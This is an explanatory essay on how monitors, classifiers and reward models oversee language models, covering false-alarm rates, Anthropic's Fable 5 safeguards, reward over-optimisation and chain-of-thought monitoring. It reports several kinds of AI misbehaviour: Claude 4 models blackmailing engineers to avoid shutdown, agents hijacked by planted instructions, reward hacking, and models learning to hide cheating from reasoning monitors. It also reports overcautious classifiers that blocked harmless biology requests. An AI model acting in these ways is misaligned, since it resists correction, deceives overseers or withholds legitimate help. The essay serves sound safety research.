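Anomaly detection researchers had already studied whether known anomalies help a detector find unknown ones. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on a large, varied collection of outliers unrelated to the anomalies in the tests.

Suppose a classifier sorts online posts into 20 topics. Outlier exposure trains it to name the right topic for ordinary posts, but to give each topic a probability of 5% when it reads sentences from Wikipedia. The training minimises

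loss on normal examples + λ × loss on outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. Afterwards, low confidence in every topic is a sign that a text is unusual.

With a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalies, the original classifier wrongly flagged 42.4% of normal posts, compared with 4.9% after outlier exposure. The outliers didn't have to resemble the new anomalies. For example, a classifier of photographed house numbers got better at detecting emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs as outliers.

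The choice of outliers mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise and got no better at finding other anomalies. Increasing the variety of outlier images from 10 classes to 30 raised a measure of detection from 78.5% to 85.1%, but using 50 classes raised it only to 85.3%. For text, making the outliers look more like normal examples helped, because the network could no longer use superficial cues to tell the two apart.

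These detectors were meant to detect anything unusual, so the results don't show that varied examples of harm teach a monitor to recognise new harm. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one kind of labelled anomaly, and found that the added training can make a detector worse at finding other kinds.

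In one experiment, the normal images were tops and the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look similar. Training on the labelled shirts improved detection of shirts and pullovers but reduced it for some dissimilar items, such as boots. The effect was larger with data on misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. Recall on the labelled kind of misuse and a similar one rose from almost zero to over 93%, while recall on two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%.

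When the labelled anomalies were sneakers, which look nothing like tops, recall rose for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags and hardly changed for other items. Ye and colleagues think that anomalies close to normal data cause larger changes in the detector's scores, which affect other items unevenly. Training on both shirts and sneakers raised recall for most items, but recall for trousers still fell.

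Training on near misses, such as a false booking confirmation worded like a true one, could make a signal less sensitive to other failures. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) illustrates this risk with coloured digits. A classifier whose training anomalies were all blue had an AUROC of 0.75 on the full range of anomalies, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained with outlier exposure.

### Transfer between harms

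Newer work on language models finds that signals often transfer between similar harms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a guard model's training data. On three of the four, the model did about as well as one trained on every topic. This is better than most of MOOD's results, but a harmful request on a new topic is a smaller change from the training data than a new kind of misconduct by the assistant.

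Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained monitors to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked them to judge whether coding agents had taken dangerous actions that nobody requested. The cyberattack training gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on records of such agents. Training on less similar subjects helped less. The monitors had no training examples of the failure, but the prompt for the new task listed sabotage and hidden side tasks among the things to look for.

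Martin and Roger also found that a monitor trained to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation. They treat this as an error because those harms fall outside the monitor's rule, and they largely corrected it with general instruction training. But some of this overreach might be useful to a developer worried about unanticipated failures.

Transfer is weaker between less similar failures. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a detector of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. When trained on sycophancy, the detector could also detect padded responses, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.62 when it was trained on either of these and tested on cheating in programming tasks, or the other way round.

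Deception varies in the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception could raise it by 0.108. But this matching is only possible for types of deception that someone has already thought of. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers more hope for a general detector. Its more flexible probes, trained on an unusually varied collection of falsehoods, worked on difficult new cases, including models lying about a hidden goal.

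Artificial examples may also differ from failures that arise naturally. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on lies that models were instructed to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies they told without being asked. Feng and colleagues made five of their seven test sets themselves, so recall on natural failures could be quite different.

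### Asking a general question

A capable language model may not need examples of a failure to catch it if its instructions are broad enough. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compared both kinds of monitor on agents that attackers had tried to hijack by planting instructions in the material the agents read.

None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of them had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it within the second benchmark. It had probably learned superficial features of each collection, such as fixed phrases in the attacks. Detectors that had outperformed their rivals also fell behind them when fewer than about half of an agent's calls used tools from the training data. Randomly hiding tool names during training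 largely solved this, because the detectors had to learn to work without them.

The general monitor did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930, although it had not been trained on either benchmark. It used a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action served a goal that the user had not set. An agent that sends money to a stranger fails this test regardless of which tool it uses or how the attacker worded the instructions.

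This result looks very different from MOOD's, where a model with written principles did worse than an ordinary guard model. MOOD's models were much smaller and had only general instruction training. But hijacking is a well-known attack, and the models behind the general monitor may have learned about it in training. The result therefore shows that a broad question can work on new tools and data, but not that it would catch a failure nobody had anticipated.

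### Reward models and rejection-only training

MOOD tests monitors, so it doesn't show how well a reward model or rejection-only training would handle the same failures. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar responses and subjects, but most of the studies it covers are about reasoning, not misconduct.

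Closer evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly ever showed a model using tools.

To fix the problem, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. When a language model selected the examples, the rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF gave a worse result. The researchers think that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations.

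Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced misconduct to about 3%. A dataset in which users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them matched the result of a dilemma dataset 28 times its size. It also led to better results on a broader test of misconduct, even though it looked less like the original dilemmas. This supports the argument for teaching a model what good behaviour looks like, but the model learned by imitating good replies, so the experiment tested the training examples more than the reward signal.

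Researchers could test this directly using MOOD's restricted data. They could train a reward model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, then count how often it prefers a false report of success to an honest account of an error. To test rejection-only training, they could penalise an assistant for the unsafe replies in the training set and measure how often it commits each of the seven withheld failures before and after training. This would also show whether penalising known failures makes unknown ones more common, as the logit formula suggests it can.

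## What each approach costs in false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so a monitor that wrongly flags a small share of harmless exchanges can still produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an assistant handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of those. The table shows the result at three false positive rates. The lower two are the refusal rates on ordinary traffic that Anthropic reported for an early and a later version of its Constitutional Classifiers.

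| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% | 5 |

At a 1% false positive rate, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 10,500. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about software that detects intruders on computer networks. He concluded that when attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

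The problem is much smaller when harmful exchanges are more common. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same monitor with a 1% false positive rate would catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be real. Test sets with a high share of harmful prompts can therefore be misleading. On 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 harmless ones, 97% of this monitor's alarms would be real.

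### Blocking, escalating and reviewing

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software blocks the reply, a 1% false positive rate means refusing 105 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable for preventing help with a nerve agent, but it would be absurd for preventing rudeness. At 0.05%, the software refuses only about five harmless exchanges for each harmful one, so blocking makes sense for a wider range of harms.

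Sending flagged exchanges to a second monitor reduces false alarms. Suppose the second monitor also catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 10,094 exchanges that the first monitor flagged at the 1% setting, it would flag about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the final alarms would be real. But the harmless exchanges that the first monitor wrongly flagged are probably harder to classify than average. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of them, it would raise 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of the final alarms would be real.

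Human reviewers are slower than classifiers and get tired. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the 1% setting requires 841 hours per million exchanges and the 0.05% setting requires about 50. At the 1% setting, only one alarm in 106 is real.

Reviewers can also start with the alarms that look most serious. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses for this. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to name any harm in the conversation, score its priority for human review and explain the assessment in a sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5 and a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These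 figures exclude harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the method's true recall could be lower. Still, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

### The Swahili test

This arithmetic assumes that the false positive rate stays where the developer set it. An anomaly detector's rate can change drastically when a new group of users arrives. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their monitors' training data. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. These are the results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B:

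| Monitor | Average recall on harmful test sets | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 6 percentage points but made the monitor unusable for Swahili speakers. If 1% of a million harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor would wrongly flag 9,840 of those 10,000 conversations, about as many as it would wrongly flag among the other 990,000.

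Adding 20 harmless examples to the data that define normal behaviour cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. The formula for Mahalanobis distance may explain why so few were enough, because it gives more weight to differences in directions where normal cases vary little. Suppose 40,000 English conversations have a variance of 0.01 along some direction in the model's activations, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the average in that direction. Their distance is 10 / √0.01 = 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal data raises the variance to about 0.06, which reduces the distance to about 41.

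The same change also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more normal. The benchmark contains none, so the unchanged recall figure doesn't show whether the repaired monitor would catch them. For the same reason, the guard model's perfect score doesn't show whether the model can distinguish harmless Swahili conversations from harmful ones or just rates almost anything in Swahili as safe.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can remove such false alarms by checking unusual conversations and adding the harmless ones to the training data. They also argue that some extra alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure. Adding harmless conversations works best when many false alarms have one obvious cause, such as a language. It would be harder with thousands of users who each do something slightly different. Even after the repair, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations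 at over seven times the intended rate.

These results strengthen the suspicion that T3 succeeded in 14 languages partly by flagging any text in those languages, harmful or not. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to safe prompts from the OpenAssistant collection and tested it on up to 800 harmful prompts in each language. They describe the model as trained only on English, and their description of the data mentions no separate set of harmless prompts for each language, so flagging everything in Japanese may have counted as success. OpenAssistant also contains conversations in other languages, so how serious this problem is depends on which prompts they used.

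The one-class SVM version of T3 had almost the same AUROC in English (0.980) as in Japanese (0.982), and the English results can't come from recognising a foreign language. But T3 could have distinguished the English prompts by their toxic wording or their source, and the Japanese ones by their language. A direct test would count how many harmless Japanese prompts T3 flags. T3 might do better than the Mahalanobis monitor did in Swahili, because some text encoders place a sentence and its translation close together.

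### Claude Fable 5

A constraint classifier usually raises false alarms near the boundary of its rule, and a developer can move that boundary outwards to be safe. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wanted to release the model quickly, so it used cautious classifiers and accepted that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). When one of them flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. A false alarm then harms the user less than if the request were refused, because the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

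Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also can't be compared with a per-exchange rate, because a session counts if it contains even one alarm. If every exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of an alarm, about 5% of 100-exchange sessions would contain at least one.

An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly the alarms fell. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a programmer might never have seen a fallback while a biologist saw them constantly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects reports of the same pattern from independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long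 tasks for AI agents, the model reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback, in which Opus 4.8 answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5 refused them. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

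The fallback was less effective on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

Anthropic soon withdrew Fable 5 because of US export controls, which followed the discovery of a jailbreak technique. The model returned at the start of July with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures recall on one known attack, and a classifier could achieve it while blocking a lot of harmless work. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that users complained the returned model was less intelligent. An outside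 tester found that the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because harmful and beneficial research can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can describe a dangerous task as research of this kind, so the first classifier had a wide safety margin and blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless.

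To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health professionals could use it for more clinical tasks.

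The 85% figure describes the number of fallbacks, not the false positive rate. If the new classifier caught every harmful request that the old one had, at least 85% of the old biology alarms were false. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so some of the removed alarms may have been real.

Most of the improvement came from describing acceptable biology more carefully, which is the main argument for training a classifier on both acceptable and forbidden examples. An equally broad signal built only from forbidden examples would have had no obvious place for those descriptions.

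The narrower classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, and tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity work.

One false alarm can affect more than one reply. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check search results and attached files, so a user can set off an alarm without typing anything suspicious. Developers who use Anthropic's API get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has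 written anything, including those the biology classifier flags, but it limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic, its safeguards should block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before but allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. paddo points to a direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but in Anthropic's results Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

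The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that it keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes. Verification can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker even when they send exactly the same request, which no classifier threshold can do. Misuse should also be rarer among verified users.

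### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Over-refusal benchmarks concentrate on the cases most likely to cause false alarms, so their false-alarm rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. OR-Bench, for example, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that might sound dangerous, a harder set of about 1,000, and a separate set of toxic prompts. If a monitor flagged 20% of borderline prompts, and one prompt in 500 were borderline, those false alarms would amount to only 0.04% of traffic.

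Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with several guard models on OR-Bench:

| Detector | Reported FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.8% | 0.891 |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 22.2% | 0.911 |
| T3, one-class SVM | 25.2% | 0.934 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 27.5% | 0.850 |
| DuoGuard | 43.5% | 0.931 |
| PolyGuard | 53.2% | 0.872 |

As in the paper's other tests, FPR@95 here is probably the share of harmful prompts a detector misses when it flags 5% of harmless ones. If so, T3 and Llama Guard 3 both flag 5% of harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 catches more of the harmful ones.

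Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 3 may be overfitted to this kind of data, since it did much worse on their other benchmarks. But T3 had the clearer advantage, because they had fitted it to OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. T3's higher AUROC still favours it for a developer who can use a different threshold.

They also tried adding a language model's safety analysis of each prompt to T3's input, alongside the prompt itself. This raised the reported FPR@95 from 22.2% to 32.7% for the Gaussian mixture version and from 25.2% to 41.0% for the one-class SVM. They think the explicit discussion of safety made borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

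These tests measure individual detectors rather than the whole system that users experience. Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards, as in the Terminal-Bench results for Fable 5.1, gives a better idea of how much useful work a current system loses.

### False alarms in training

A false alarm from a monitor deprives one user of one reply, but a false alarm in a training signal penalises good behaviour, which makes the model less likely to behave that way with anyone.

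Suppose a nursing student asks how a toxin affects the nerves, and the original model explains it 90% of the time and refuses the other 10%. The signal wrongly scores the explanation as dangerous help, 3 points below a refusal. In the ideal solution for RLHF, with β at 1, the explanation's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × exp(−3), or about 0.045, while the refusal's stays at 0.1, so the trained model explains the toxin only 31% of the time. It may also refuse similar questions that the signal never scored.

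The effect of false alarms depends heavily on which good replies the signal flags. Suppose it takes 5 points from 1% of good replies. If those replies are chosen at random, every kind of good reply loses 0.05 points on average, which barely changes the choice between them. If they are all of one kind, that kind loses the full 5 points and its weight falls by a factor of about 150. An honest report of a calendar error that the model gave 20% of the time before the penalty would almost vanish, at 0.2%, if the signal didn't also penalise the false confirmation. The false positive rate is 1% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that number would not see the difference.

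Each approach is likely to make its own systematic mistakes. A rejection-only signal tends to penalise harmless replies that resemble its bad examples. It doesn't penalise refusals or reward helpful replies, so each of these mistakes makes the model more cautious and nothing offsets the effect. A reward model can correct this if its raters mark down needless refusals, but raters who dislike a whole subject will teach the model to avoid it.

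An anomaly detector would penalise whatever is new. When the calendar returns an error, the detector might flag the honest reply and the false confirmation equally, so the penalty wouldn't favour either. But an agent influences which situations it meets, so it could reduce its penalties by calling the calendar less often or avoiding tasks that might end in unfamiliar ways. A constraint classifier with a wide safety margin would train the model to avoid the margin as well as the forbidden area, so a model trained on Fable 5's first biology rules might have learned to avoid biology altogether.

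Developers also have more trouble noticing false alarms that result from training the model. A user who sees a fallback notice can report it, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its safeguards. But if an assistant has learned to give vague answers about toxins, the user gets no notice and may assume that it can't give better ones. Developers therefore have to find these false alarms themselves by testing the model on harmless requests before and after training. These false alarms also take more work to fix. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology safeguards by retraining a separate classifier, but removing the same excess caution from the model itself would have required retraining the model.

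## How each signal holds up under attack and under training pressure

A signal that raises few false alarms on ordinary traffic can still fail under attack or training pressure. Attackers look for inputs that a filter misses. Training reinforces behaviour that earns a high reward, so it moves a model towards whatever the signal fails to penalise, even when nobody intends harm.

Training usually searches for a signal's weaknesses more thoroughly than attackers do. An attacker may learn only whether the filter blocked an attempt, while a training algorithm gets a score for every output and adjusts the model to score higher. But a developer can stop training at any point, while attackers can keep trying.

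### Four strategies

Suppose an agent can complete a programming task in four ways, and the software that marks its work gives these rewards:

| Strategy | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary honest work | 1 |
| New honest method | 1.5 |
| Unforeseen cheat | 2 |
| Known cheat | 3 |

Without oversight, the known cheat pays best. An oversight signal changes that.

| Signal | Strategy that now pays best |
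|---|---|
| Blocklist of known cheats | Unforeseen cheat |
| Allowlist of ordinary work | Ordinary honest work |
| Reward model in place of the task reward | Whichever strategy it happens to score highest |
| Constraint classifier with a rule against cheating | New honest method if it recognises the unforeseen cheat, otherwise that cheat |

Only the allowlist is certain to prevent both cheats, and it does so by giving up the new honest method.

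Training rarely makes an agent settle entirely on the highest-reward strategy. How close it gets depends on β, the strength of training in the ideal solution for RLHF. Suppose the agent initially does ordinary work 90% of the time, uses the new method 5% of the time, the unforeseen cheat 4% and the known cheat 1%. The last column assumes the blocklist eliminates the known cheat.

| β | Known cheat, no blocklist | Unforeseen cheat, no blocklist | Unforeseen cheat, with blocklist |
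|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 68% | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 80% |

The blocklist does little harm or good under weak training. Under strong training, it raises the unforeseen cheat from 3% to 80%, but it is still worth having because the two honest strategies together also rise from under 1% to 20%.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what happens when developers keep extending such a blocklist. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then plans to give them cocaine, then to invent a drug that isn't on the list, then to pay humans to administer heroin. Each new plan is the smallest change that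 avoids the latest penalty.

After enough penalties, the AI goes back to helpful work only because it can't think of a better option, so the list looks complete. When the AI becomes more capable again, it finds another better option, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

Yudkowsky expects this problem when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many options to list, and it has no complete definition of what people want. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and check that no other square is nearly the same. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it needs no list of bad moves. The maths checkers that made penalties work so well for Zhu and colleagues also apply an exact definition of success, since they reject every wrong answer.

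Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a design that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and that he didn't expect sensible developers to build one. Yudkowsky thought they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a large range of options. He bet that even systems designed to seek human approval would at some point maximise in this way.

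Developers now correct rewards one fault at a time, as in the penalty Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy. But language models start from human text, and training usually limits how far they move from it, which keeps β modest. The story therefore applies better to very strong training than to a light correction.

### Staying close to known examples

Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is an allowlist with some room for new cases. In an example from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a learner knows that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. A list of just the four known members would be safest, but it would never admit anything new. The learner should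 therefore look for a rule that is both simple and narrow.

The article applies this to an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five good burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule doesn't need to mention poison. A narrow rule might exclude poison anyway, because none of the good burritos contained any. But the rule has to describe the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Similarly, a false booking confirmation can look exactly like a true one to a detector that reads only the reply.

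A conservative system could also send unusual steps to a person instead of forbidding them. In the four-strategy example, a reviewer could then approve the new honest method, if they could tell it apart from the unforeseen cheat.

Yudkowsky concedes that a strong enough search may find something dangerous inside even a narrow boundary. Suppose 1 in 10,000 plans that a detector accepts is a cheat, and every cheat gets a higher reward than any honest plan. An agent that picks an accepted plan at random will almost never cheat. If it compares 100 random accepted plans and takes the one with the highest reward, it will cheat about 1% of the time. If it compares 10,000, it will cheat about 63% of the time, even though the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.

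Christiano (2016) doubted that developers need to build in conservatism. If a judge can recognise a bad burrito, its rewards already give the learner an incentive to stick to definite burritos. This depends on the judge being powerful enough, but he thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judges. A judge that checks 1% of outputs can use 50 times as much computation on each as the system used to make it, and total computation rises by only half. Yudkowsky asked what would happen with poisons that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano accepted that finding a strategy that lets the judge win was the biggest open problem for his approach.

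### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model is a judge of this kind, and researchers have measured how it fails when training optimises hard against it. It is difficult to know how good the outputs really are, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

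They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original give to the trained model's outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N sampling: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d),

where α is roughly the initial rate of improvement and β, here unrelated to the strength of training, measures how quickly the small reward model stops being a good guide. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

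| Candidates (N) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The small reward model's score would rise throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

They suggest two main causes. The first is noise in the scores. If true quality and random error vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. This makes the gains smaller than they look but can't make the gold score fall. The second cause, outputs unlike the training data, probably explains the fall. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

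Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage from over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

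The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, two rounds would add 0.69, four 1.39 and eight 2.08, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69. This projection from their formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation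 with diminishing returns.

More recent work estimates how far a given amount of data allows a model to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It suggests letting K grow with ln M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, so a thousand times as much data supports twice the divergence and about 41% more gain. Collecting preferences is therefore an expensive way to make strong optimisation safe.

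Both studies treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure how badly a reward model copies its raters but not the raters' own mistakes. By that standard, the flattery that ChatGPT users rewarded would have counted as real improvement. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### Penalties that hide the reasoning

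Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning and may find an open plan to cheat. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomasz Korbak describes work by his OpenAI colleague Bowen Baker suggesting that using such a monitor as a reward during training makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for visible bad reasoning could learn to hide it and keep misbehaving.

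This is a severe case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If the penalty applies only to cheating that the reasoning reveals, the nearest alternative is to cheat in the same way but leave the plan out of the reasoning, which still earns the full task reward of 3.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that reasoning nobody penalises tends to stay informative because the model gains nothing by censoring it, and training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer. But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can come to conceal cheating even when training puts no pressure on the reasoning.

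They also prove a limit on how much any monitor can gain from reading the model's reasoning. Let I be the information about whether the model will misbehave that the reasoning provides beyond the prompt, measured in natural-log units. Reading the reasoning can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, that limit is 10 percentage points.

Their remedy is to reward reasoning that is informative about the output. For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought, and the reward compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all of them. Suppose the model writes four chains, and a piece of cheating code has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after each of the others. The average is 27.5%, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07, before an adjustment for length. If the reasoning is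 so vague that the code is equally likely after any of the four, the reward is zero. In their experiments, this kept the reasoning informative even while the model trained against a monitor.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, then used a similar reward to repair a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. One version of the training also limited how much the model's outputs could change after a given chain of thought, to discourage the model from developing a private code.

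| Model | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheats caught by the monitor | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

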